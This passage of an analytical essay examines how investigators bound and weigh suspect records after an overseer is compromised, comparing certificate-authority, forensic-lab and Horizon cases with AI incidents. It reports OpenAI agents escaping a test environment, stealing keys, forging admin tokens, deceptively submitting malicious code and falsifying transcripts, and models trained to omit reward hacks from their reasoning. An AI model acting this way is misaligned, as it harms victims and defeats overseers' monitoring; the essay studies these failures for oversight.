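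An agent that wanted to fool a scorer would have had most reason to use the technique near the end of its run, just before submitting its answer. But some transcripts lack their final part, and many of the most important agents stopped abruptly at about 1:30 on 12 July, probably before they could submit anything. The sudden stop may be why the team found only tests, and it makes the absence of serious use weaker evidence than it would be if all the agents had finished.

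The team did not look thoroughly for messages announcing a successful erasure, which would have been a good way to test the argument. An agent could also have skipped the intermediate stages by gaining control of the system that stored the transcripts and editing them directly. The argument makes widespread hidden tampering before 13 July unlikely. It is much less convincing as evidence that no agent secretly altered the records, and it does not cover the following week, when agents gained far more access to OpenAI's systems.

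### A late copy and a limited period

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents had administrator access to the server for part of the previous week, so they may have been able to edit or delete messages beforehand.

Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much. They saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages, and could think of little reason for agents to do so. In the tracing test, 93 of the 100 messages matched an action in a transcript, which would be surprising if agents had forged or rewritten many of them. But the transcripts ended around 13 July, before most of the period when deletion would have been easiest. The team also did not receive the transcripts of the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Comparing the board with a copy made before 13 July and kept elsewhere would show whether messages had since disappeared,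 but neither report mentions such a copy.

OpenAI also limited the team's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that an agent first gained administrator access to the server on 26 June and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates suit an investigation of the attack, but they leave out the message boards that agents had been using during training since May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. An investigation of the records themselves would have needed to include the break-in, because it may have affected the copy of the board.

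Nearly all the transcripts within the agreed dates were from 7 July or later, and the team saw only one from before OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July. The replacement started with an empty message board. OpenAI assured the team that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and 6 July. According to its own report, OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, so somebody may still be able to check that claim.

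The team's relationship with OpenAI was a further limitation. Its members wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), so three people could have read only a small part of them. They gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, and most of the others ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

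GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes made serious mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and in another task it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to accept an agent's own view of events. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

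Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it had recognized as unwanted, and reading about this cooperation might have made it more likely to do the same again. They noticed no specific lie but were not confident they would have noticed one.

When GPT-5.6 Sol reported that a certain agent wrote a certain message, it could point to the action, and a person could look it up. The 93 exact matches and the 96 altered transcripts are findings of this kind, although the team could not check everything. A report that no agent had erased its tracks gives a person no specific action to look up. The most reassuring conclusions therefore depend most on the model's competence and honesty.

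The AI models that Dai and colleagues tested also made many errors in spotting altered transcripts, which would be a reason for caution on its own. Repeating the searches with a model from another developer would have reduced the risk that the investigator shared the agents' tendencies.

Hugging Face did use another developer's model, though for a different reason. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then analyzed its logs with GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download. It ran the model on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. The disclosure reports that the analysis took hours instead of days but does not give an error rate.

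### The stolen key and the rebuilt systems

On 13 July agents stole the key that OpenAI's server used to sign administrator tokens and forged a token, which the server accepted. Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the stolen key where the earlier agents had left it and forged a new administrator token. As in Microsoft's case, the key still worked for anyone who had a copy because OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft and replaced it.

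This server's records therefore remain suspect after 13 July, even though Hugging Face had shut the agents out by then and most of them had stopped running. The suspect period lasts at least until OpenAI's response on 19 and 20 July, when staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An administrator's name in the records from that week is weak evidence that a person took the recorded action.

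The events of 19 July also raise doubts about some of OpenAI's other records. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03. At 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors. The alert came before the agents had these credentials, and OpenAI does not report that they used them. But an investigator would want to know whether the agents could have used them to silence the sensors or send false data for the rest of the day. At 17:11, 26 minutes before OpenAI's staff began to stop the test, agents deleted some of the temporary systems they had created.

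OpenAI preserved some evidence during its response. It kept the storage of the server it had replaced in early July and files from an outside account the agents had used for storage. It also locked away the research model, so neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it during the investigation. Someone could still use the model later to study how the agents behaved, but rerunning it would not show what a particular agent had done in July.

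The company also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had taken over, and began rebuilding the rest of the affected system, including a database and its storage. This was a sensible way to remove intruders, but it can destroy evidence that hasn't been copied. OpenAI does not say whether its staff copied the machines' disks first. Fox-IT depended on such copies to reconstruct the DigiNotar break-in.

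### "No evidence" and "verified clean"

Both companies had to tell outsiders how far the damage extended. OpenAI reported that agents had planted an altered version of a trusted piece of software on its server, but that it had found no evidence that any other process had downloaded or run it. OpenAI does not say which records it used to reach this finding. The finding is reassuring if OpenAI had complete records of what each machine ran, stored where the agents could not change them, but much less so if it relied on the download log of the server the agents controlled.

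Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with its public models and datasets, and that its published software packages were "verified clean". The second claim is stronger. The company could verify a package by comparing its hash with one recorded before the attack, or by rebuilding it from trusted source code. Either method would reveal a change even if the intruder had erased all the logs. The disclosure does not describe what the check involved.

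Dubach makes a similar point about Hugging Face's later findings, which included no sign that anyone had copied its databases in bulk. A search of certain logs cannot prove that nothing left the company. The strength of this evidence depends on what the logs covered and whether copying data would normally have left an entry. The State Department's mailbox logs in the Microsoft case were a favorable example. But at Hugging Face, agents had gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers, so they may have been able to reach some of the logs.

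OpenAI was less guarded about customer data, stating that the incident had no impact on it. This may well be true, since the agents were in a research environment separate from OpenAI's products. But the report gives no evidence, so readers cannot tell whether the company checked for an effect or inferred from the separation that none was possible.

### Records outside OpenAI

Hugging Face's logs were useful to investigators partly because OpenAI did not control them. On 27 July the company published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a technical timeline that the software developer Simon Willison, writing on his blog as Willison (2026), called extremely detailed. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

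| Date | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The transcripts and the message board also show activity peaking on 11 July. The end date matches too, since agents wrote on 13 July that their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working. However, the actions on 9 July include the agents' escape from their test environment, which Hugging Face's servers could not have recorded. At least part of the timeline must therefore come from other evidence, so the later days are the better independent check.

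Most of the 17,600 actions had no effect at all. The timeline also helps to confirm that the agents showed some restraint. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. According to Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline and is quoted in Fortune (2026), agents sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the effect. This similar restraint in the victim's records makes the agent's stated reasoning more believable, although the records do not show why the agents were careful.

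The two companies compared records and discovered that they were investigating the same incident. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the agents' outside storage account. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as when OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible.

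Hugging Face then reported that the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account had also appeared in its investigation. Either match alone might have had another explanation, since agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where anyone could have copied them. Together they were strong evidence, because the companies had collected their records separately, before either knew of the connection. Until then, OpenAI had not known that the agents it had caught misbehaving had caused this break-in, and Hugging Face had not known who was behind the attack it had recorded in detail.

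Records held by outsiders are less helpful for working out what an agent intended. On 1 October the company Asymmetric Security published a report about other OpenAI agents, which had gained unauthorized access to Australian government websites and targeted other public bodies between March and September. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), the agents had opened private accounts on a web analytics service, which concealed their searches, and had created temporary email inboxes, one of which would delete itself after 48 hours.

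Asymmetric Security could not determine whether the agents had deliberately covered their tracks, so the article's headline is too strong. An agent might choose a temporary inbox to hide something or because it is free and quick to set up, and the traces on the service would be the same in either case. The agent's transcript might show the reason, if OpenAI released it and the agent's written reasoning mentioned the choice.

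The article also repeats OpenAI's statement that its models had tried and failed to erase or modify their logs during internal tests. As far as anyone has found, this is true of existing entries, but at least 96 agents made their transcripts record something false.

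## Google's training error, 2026: reasoning records that no longer meant the same

A transcript can mislead even if nobody has altered it. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this reasoning along with the actions. If a coding agent writes that it will edit the tests because it cannot fix the program, the monitor doesn't have to detect the cheating from the code alone.

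In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model during training for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o was much better at detecting these hacks when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

The method works only if the reasoning still reflects what the model does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this could depend on how developers train their models. If they reward a model only for correct results, training doesn't directly push it to make its reasoning look good. But if they also reward the reasoning, training may change what the model writes without changing how it reaches its decisions.

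### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. It gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

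Suppose an attempt that passes the tests scores 1, and the grader subtracts 0.8 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest work passes 30% of the time, so it scores 0.3 on average. A shortcut that always passes scores 0.2 if the model writes about it and 1 if it doesn't. The penalty makes honest work score higher than a shortcut the model mentions, but an unmentioned shortcut still scores highest. Honest work would score highest only if the grader could also recognize shortcuts from the code.

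*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google compared the start and end of training in a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

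Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused its disappearance in the other one. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since a model may simply get better at finding shortcuts as training goes on.

The 61% fall is in how often the terms appeared, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts may have fallen much less. If reward hacks became 26% more common, as the features associated with them did, the model would have mentioned about 89 of every 100 hacks at the start and 80 of every 126 at the end, a fall of only 10%. It may have been discussing its shortcuts more briefly or in vaguer terms.

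### Genuine records, weaker verdicts

Nobody broke into anything at Google, and the transcripts contain exactly what the model wrote, so a hash chain would verify and an outsider's copy would match. OpenAI's agents in July had made some of their transcripts record something false, but a transcript from Google's run could mislead just by leaving something out. Even a monitor that read the transcripts as accurately as before could miss more.

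A hypothetical monitor illustrates the effect on past verdicts. It reads only the reasoning, flags every reward hack the model mentions, and never raises a false alarm. It checks 1,000 tasks at the start of the training run and 1,000 at the end. The figure of 100 hacks at the start is invented, and the other figures follow from Google's percentages.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
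| Reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning, so flagged | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned, so missed | 11 | 46 |
| Clean verdicts | 911 | 920 |
| Share of clean verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The model was hacking more often and the monitor was missing four times as many hacks, but anyone tracking only the number of alarms would see a slight improvement. Most clean verdicts in this example are still correct, but only because the model worked honestly on most tasks.

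An alarm based on an admission in the model's reasoning is still good evidence that the model took a shortcut or considered one, because this penalty gave it no incentive to admit to one falsely. Verdicts from a monitor that also examined the code should have lost less value than those based on reasoning alone, so an investigator needs to know what the monitor read.

It is less clear which subjects the problem affects. The penalty was for shortcuts, but a model that learns to leave them out of its reasoning might also leave out other things a grader would dislike. Google's figures are not enough to tell whether this happened.

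### What Anthropic and OpenAI concluded about their own errors

Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

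Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without writing its thoughts down. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Its performance did not suffer, so it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording, but reasoning that left out a shortcut would also pass this test.

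Anthropic argued more broadly that a model cannot do long step-by-step reasoning about a topic without writing about it. This offers some protection against complicated hidden plans, but less against a simple shortcut. Anthropic acknowledged that some misconduct, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not need much reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. Anthropic had exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to the training signal, apparently because it had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research considered the repeated errors a sign of inadequate processes, but noted that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its safety case. It also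 guessed that other features of Anthropic's training had done more than these accidents to keep thoughts out of the reasoning.

The same article praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a tool to search its past training runs and found that graders had read the reasoning of some of its recent models too. So a developer that has disclosed no such error may not have looked for one.

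OpenAI judged that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed. Seeing the reasoning had made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models had stayed fairly constant. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. They estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or similar things.

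The review gives an example of what OpenAI's evidence could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked down only those:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 attempts in a million

The general measure would barely change, but over a very large training run the model might still learn never to mention the goal. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

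Google's finding of a large effect is compatible with OpenAI's finding of little or none. Google's grader penalized shortcuts, which should increase the number that go unmentioned, and Google counted those. OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning, but it apparently had little effect on their scores, and OpenAI's main measure was general. OpenAI's result would be more reassuring if OpenAI had also tested for the rare admissions that a grader was most likely to penalize.

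### A suspect window without a date

At DigiNotar and DigiCert, investigators tried to find out when an intruder got in. A date is less useful here because a company may run several versions of a model at once, so an investigator needs to know which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, wrote the transcript.

The suspect window begins at the first training step that used a score affected by the reasoning. Redwood Research suggests changing the reasoning in a sample of attempts, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the score changes. A developer that kept its old grading code could run this test on each version to find when the error began. Inspecting a random sample of the grader's inputs can also reveal an error. If 8% of inputs contained reasoning, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be about 1 in 4,000. But if 0.01% did, a sample of that size would have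 about a 1% chance of catching the error.

A checkpoint from just after the error began may have changed very little. Google's start and end figures do not show when the silence became common. Finding that out would require testing checkpoints from in between.

Correcting the grader ends the pressure but not the period in which the records are suspect, because the model keeps what it has learned unless later training changes it. A new model can also inherit the habit if its developer continues training from an affected checkpoint or trains it on transcripts that an affected model wrote. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

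Suppose a penalty reached the reasoning of model A between steps 2,000 and 6,000 of its training.

| Model | How the developer made it | Is its reasoning suspect because of this error? |
|---|---|---|
| A at step 1,500 | Before the error | No |
| A at step 8,000 | After the correction | Yes, unless tests show that the effect has gone |
| B | Continued from A at step 5,000 | Yes |
| C | Continued from A at step 1,500, with transcripts written by A at step 8,000 | Yes, though perhaps less |
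| D | Continued from A at step 1,500, with no transcripts from affected models | No |

Training records could clear model D if they showed which checkpoint it came from and everything it learned from. Because these are also oversight records, they would be more convincing if an outsider had held hashes of the checkpoints and datasets since before the dispute. Training records cannot clear B or C. Their developer would have to show that the models mention their shortcuts about as often as a similar model with no affected ancestors, and would also need to test for other omissions.

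Even model D's reasoning might be incomplete for other reasons. At the start of Google's run, the model's reasoning already did not mention 11.2% of its reward hacks. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

### Checking the old verdicts

An investigator who doubts a clean verdict can ignore the reasoning and judge the result, for example by reading the finished program in a coding task and running tests the model never saw. This works on old transcripts because they still accurately record the model's actions and outputs. But some reward hacks are hard to recognize. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, the monitor reliably detected about 90%. It had trouble when a model did only the part of a task that the grader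 would check, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

Comparing the affected model with an earlier checkpoint can show how much its reasoning has changed. The investigator gives both models the same tasks, identifies the shortcuts from the results, and counts how many each model mentioned in its reasoning. A change as large as Google's would be obvious from a hundred shortcuts by each model. Rare admissions are much harder to study. If the earlier model mentioned a worrying goal once in 1,000 attempts, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no mention in 300 attempts, so finding none from either model would prove little.

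A difference between checkpoints could also come from the rest of the training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through that reasoning as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend from the institute's own testing. A fairer comparison is with a model that had the same amount of training without the error, like Google's second run.

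Retraining can provide such a model, but it is expensive. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its general measure, but did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A retrained model can replace the affected one in future work, but it cannot be used to find out what the affected model left out of a particular transcript.

Further training might repair a model at lower cost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. A developer who had made a training error by accident would know less about the damage than the researchers did. The repair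 would also improve only the transcripts the model wrote afterward.

Researchers can also look for signs of unwritten thoughts in a model's internal activity. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's tools indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. There is no evidence that the grading error caused this omission. If the developer kept the checkpoint that produced an old transcript, an investigator can run the transcript through it again and examine the internal activity, though the tools may miss some kinds of thoughts that matter.

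## How the cases set the start and end of the suspect window

A developer that has kept its checkpoints can test them to find when a training error began to matter. In the other cases, somebody had to choose calendar dates, often before anyone knew what had happened.

| Case | Last point known to be good | Earliest possible compromise | First sign of trouble | Discovery | Boundary, and who chose it |
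|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | None | 17 June 2011, if the recovered traces are complete | 2 July: attempts to sign certificates | 19 July by staff, 28 August by the public | Mozilla: 1 July, at first. Dutch government and browser makers: everything |
| DigiCert's CT2 log | Tree head of 17:00:02 on 2 May 2020 | Months earlier, when DigiCert installed the flawed software | 2–3 May: the intruder's own services on the servers | 3 May | DigiCert: 17:00:02 on 2 May. Chrome: 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May |
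| Microsoft's signing key | None | 2016, when Microsoft created the key | 15 June 2023: odd mailbox access at the State Department | 26 June 2023 | Microsoft: 15 May 2023, as the start of the intrusion |
| Annie Dookhan | None | 2003, when she joined the Hinton laboratory | From 2004: far more results than her colleagues | June 2011 (missing samples), August 2012 (confession) | Massachusetts high court: every certificate she signed as a chemist |
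| Sonja Farak | None | 2004, when she joined the Amherst laboratory | Shrinking stocks of drug standards | January 2013 | Massachusetts high court: her own results, all results from 2009, all methamphetamine results from her time there |
| Horizon | None | 1996, the first pilots | Shortfalls that subpostmasters could not explain | 2019, in the High Court | Parliament: 23 September 1996 to 31 December 2018 |
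| OpenAI's agents | None reported | Unclear: agents had message boards in training by May 2026 | 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | 19–20 July | OpenAI: 26 June to 13 July, for the outside investigation |

Only DigiCert could say when its records were last good, and nobody produced the outside copy of the tree head that would have confirmed the date. In the other cases, the best available start date was usually the day a key came into use, a job began or a computer system went live. This is partly why the courts and Parliament set such wide windows.

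The organization under suspicion usually set the first boundary, and the window was often too narrow. DigiNotar believed by the end of July that it had contained the break-in. The Massachusetts health department looked at only about 90 of Dookhan's samples, and the state at first put the start of Farak's misconduct about six months before her arrest. Such an organization has an interest in a small window, but it has also seen little of the evidence yet, so a narrow first estimate does not necessarily mean bad faith. DigiCert was an exception, since Rowley moved its cut-off back within two hours.

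A boundary can also come from an agreement about what to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had some data from after 13 July but ended their charts on that day because OpenAI had set it as the limit. The end of the charts is therefore not evidence that the agents' activity stopped then.

### Choosing the start

The compromise must have begun before the first confirmed misuse, so a suspect window that starts there misses earlier bad records, even though direct evidence makes it the easiest starting point to defend. DigiNotar's intruder made the first false certificate on 10 July, nine days after reaching the certificate authority servers. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, the intruder had already set up tools on 4 July to copy files automatically from one of those servers. An investigator who started the window on 10 July would have trusted six days of logs from a machine the intruder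 was already using.

Starting the window at the last outside anchor has the opposite risk of casting doubt on honest records made between the anchor and the break-in. For DigiCert, this meant doubting two hours of promises. A company that deposits a copy of its log once a year could lose nearly a year of good records. The anchor also has to date from before the overseer was compromised.

The window could also start when the weakness first existed. This requires no evidence about what the intruder did, which is useful when the logs are gone, but the weakness may have existed for months or years before anyone exploited it. O'Brien mentioned this option for CT2 and rejected it.

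It can also be hard to tell when a weakness began. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it believed the hacking group had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft finished buying the company in April 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, and the engineer brought the device along. The known intrusion into that network ran from April to August 2021, but the weakness had probably been there since soon after the purchase.

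The oldest surviving log is the worst basis for a start date, because its date depends on how long someone kept records, not on when anything went wrong. Microsoft's published date of 15 May 2023 has this problem. The outside investigators at OpenAI had almost no transcripts from before 7 July, so they could say little about the first 11 days of their assigned period.

The window should open at the last outside anchor. If there isn't one, it should open at the latest date when evidence the intruder could not reach shows the overseer was still sound. If no such evidence exists, the remaining option is the date the weakness began. The window should start no later than the first confirmed misuse. Different records may need different windows. The Massachusetts court, for example, gave methamphetamine results an earlier start than results for other drugs.

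### Why the end is uncertain too

Discovery often does not stop an intruder. DigiNotar's staff found the first false certificates on 19 July, and the intruder made another 124 the next day. Staff shut down the certificate authority servers on the night of 21 July, but a machine inside the network contacted the intruder's addresses on 22 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found traces of the intruder in the outer network up to 24 July.

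An outside security firm told DigiNotar on 27 July that the intruder had compromised one web server and one authority server. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight authority servers. The clean-up therefore relied on far too low an estimate of the damage, and the false Google certificate kept working until 29 August. The suspect window for the servers' logs would reasonably end in late July at the earliest. For the certificates, it would end on 1 September, when DigiNotar's status service began rejecting unknown serial numbers.

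Similarly, the State Department had established by 19 June 2023 that the hacking group had entered six of its mail accounts. The group entered six more between 21 and 24 June, after the department had reported the intrusion and while it was investigating with Microsoft. Microsoft disabled the stolen key on 24 June. It also had to clear stored data in other systems so that credentials the group had already obtained with the key would stop working.

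Microsoft then saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords). The company took this as a sign that it had shut the group out. This is fairly good evidence, because a group with another working key would have had little need to phish. But the group might have been saving a second key for later, and the Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that the question of whether the group had taken other keys was still unresolved.

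Investigators sometimes have a reason to leave a compromised system running. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to weigh disabling the affected mail systems against keeping them running to study the intrusion and check that the group could not return. Investigators may learn a lot about the intruder from the records of such a period, but those records still belong inside the suspect window.

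The safest end date is the day when every copied key, password and account has stopped working and somebody has checked that the intruder has no other way in. Removing the intruder isn't enough, as OpenAI found when later agents used a signing key that earlier agents had stolen.

### A simple model of the start

Suppose an outside copy shows that an overseer was good at time *g*, and other evidence proves that it was bad at time *b*. If the compromise was equally likely to begin at any moment in between, the probability that it had begun by time *t* is:

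(*t* − *g*) / (*b* − *g*)

With a gap of 30 days, the chance that the overseer was already compromised by day 6 is 6/30, or 20%. By day 27 it is 90%. The chance that a record from either day is false is usually lower, because an intruder may leave most records alone.

The time *t* has to be when the overseer really made the record. Because a thief can backdate a signature, *t* for a signed document should be the date of the earliest proof that the document existed.

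The assumption that every day is equally likely often fails. A common reason is that a weakness becomes public during the gap, as the flaw in Salt did shortly before the CT2 break-in. Suppose the announcement comes on day 24, and the investigator thinks there is an 80% chance that the intruder arrived after it. The remaining 20% is spread evenly over the first 24 days. The chance that the compromise had begun by day 6 is then:

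20% × 6/24 = 5%

For day 27, the figure is 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. Both records look more trustworthy than they did under the simple model, because the intruder probably arrived late.

Figures on how long intruders usually go unnoticed can also help. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Google's incident-response business, gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in the previous period. Suppose *b* is the day of discovery, the chance of discovery is the same every day, and half of all intruders are discovered within 14 days. A record from day 6 is suspect only if the intruder had been there for at least 24 days by the time of discovery. Given that the intrusion began within the 30-day gap, the probability of this is about 10%, half of what the simple model gives.

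But a median from ordinary break-ins is a poor guide to how long spies and insiders go undetected. Mandiant attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stay undetected for longer, often on network-edge devices that lack standard monitoring. So the longest intrusions may be the ones with the fewest logs to date them. The median also leaves out intrusions that nobody has discovered or dated, and the theft of Microsoft's key still has no date.

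The time before discovery varies widely across the cases. DigiCert found its intruder within about a day. At DigiNotar, 32 days passed between the first break-in and the discovery of false certificates. Farak's misconduct went on for nearly nine years.

Farak's case also doesn't fit the model, because her misconduct grew in stages and had no single starting point. Dating the start of each kind of misconduct separately would be more accurate than using one probability for all of it.

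### Three ways to treat the records

There is no standard procedure for handling the records once the window is set. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is the current incident-response guide from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST explains that this revision focuses on continuous improvement because the details of responding to an incident change too often, and vary too much between organizations, for a single fixed publication. The cases include three policies: discard everything the overseer produced, discard only what falls in the window, or judge each record separately.

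**Discarding everything** has the great advantage of not depending on an uncertain date. The case for it is strongest when nobody can tell good records from bad ones, a single false record could do serious harm, and people can replace the good ones. DigiNotar's certificates met these conditions fairly well, partly because the intruder may have been able to make near-copies of genuine ones.

When this policy is wrong, honest people lose records they depended on. Rejecting CT2 completely would have broken millions of websites' certificates, with little benefit to Chrome's users. The harm was different in the Horizon cases, where the Act cleared some guilty people along with the innocent.

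The policy is also bad for investigators. If Fox-IT had ignored DigiNotar's logs because the intruder could edit them, it would have lost most of its list of 531 false certificates. About 7% of the transcripts from OpenAI's agents contained altered entries, but the transcripts were also the main evidence of how the agents had altered them. An investigator can still read a suspect log for clues, even though it makes sense to stop a browser from accepting a suspect certificate automatically.

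**Discarding only the records from the suspect window** protects people who relied on the overseer while it was sound. Anyone can apply the rule by checking a date, and everyone with a record from the same day gets the same treatment. O'Brien made a version of this argument when defending Chrome's later cut-off for CT2.

Where to put the cut-off depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose that accepting a record from after the compromise does *r* times as much harm as rejecting an honest one. Under the simple model, the two risks balance at:

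cut-off = *g* + (*b* − *g*) / (1 + *r*)

In a 30-day gap, the cut-off falls on day 15 if accepting a bad record is as harmful as rejecting a good one, and on day 3 if it is nine times worse. The formula treats every record made after the compromise as harmful, so it puts the cut-off somewhat too early if the intruder left most of them alone. The Dutch interior minister's remark that 2% uncertainty was enough to reject DigiNotar's certificates implies that accepting a false certificate is at least 49 times as harmful as losing a genuine one. He probably didn't mean the figure literally, but a ratio that high is not unreasonable when false certificates could expose people in Iran to surveillance.

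If the window opens too late, people continue to fully trust bad records, and the mistake can be hard to notice. A Massachusetts judge found that Farak's misconduct began in July 2012, and people she had helped convict before then had to wait for defense lawyers to uncover the withheld evidence. The policy also fails against backdating unless outside proof shows when each record was made.

**Judging each record** is the only policy that could in principle get every record right. It works best when there is an easy and reliable way to tell good records from bad ones, as Microsoft had for recent tokens. It also suits records that matter a great deal to one person, such as the evidence behind a conviction, where other evidence may show whether the record is sound.

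Testing records can go wrong if the test is poor, as at DigiNotar, where investigators had to recognize false certificates by their strange names. It can also be too slow to help, as it was for most people with Horizon convictions and most defendants in Dookhan's cases. Most of the harm from these delays fell on people who had done nothing to compromise the records.

Some of the better solutions rejected every record unless other evidence supported it. The Massachusetts court did this for Dookhan's cases in *Bridgeman*, and DigiNotar's status service did it automatically for certificates. This approach doesn't require an exact start date, and it can save many genuine records. However, it depends on the other evidence being sound, and DigiNotar's back-office records were open to some doubt.

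## How much a suspect record still proves, and what to re-check first

To judge old records one at a time, an investigator has to estimate how much each one still proves. That depends on how likely it is that the overseer was already compromised at the time, how common bad behavior is, how well the monitor worked when nobody interfered with it, and whether interference was more likely when there was something to hide.

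### The weight of a clean verdict

In an invented example, an AI agent misbehaves in 2% of its runs, and its monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and mistakenly flags 2% of the good ones. The 2% misbehavior rate is a realistic starting point. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding agent sessions and found severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2% of them, with severe cases of misrepresenting success about as common.

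Out of 10,000 runs, 200 are bad and 9,800 are good. The monitor gives a clean verdict to 20 of the bad runs and 9,604 of the good ones, so the risk that a run with a clean verdict was bad is:

20 / (20 + 9,604) = 0.21%

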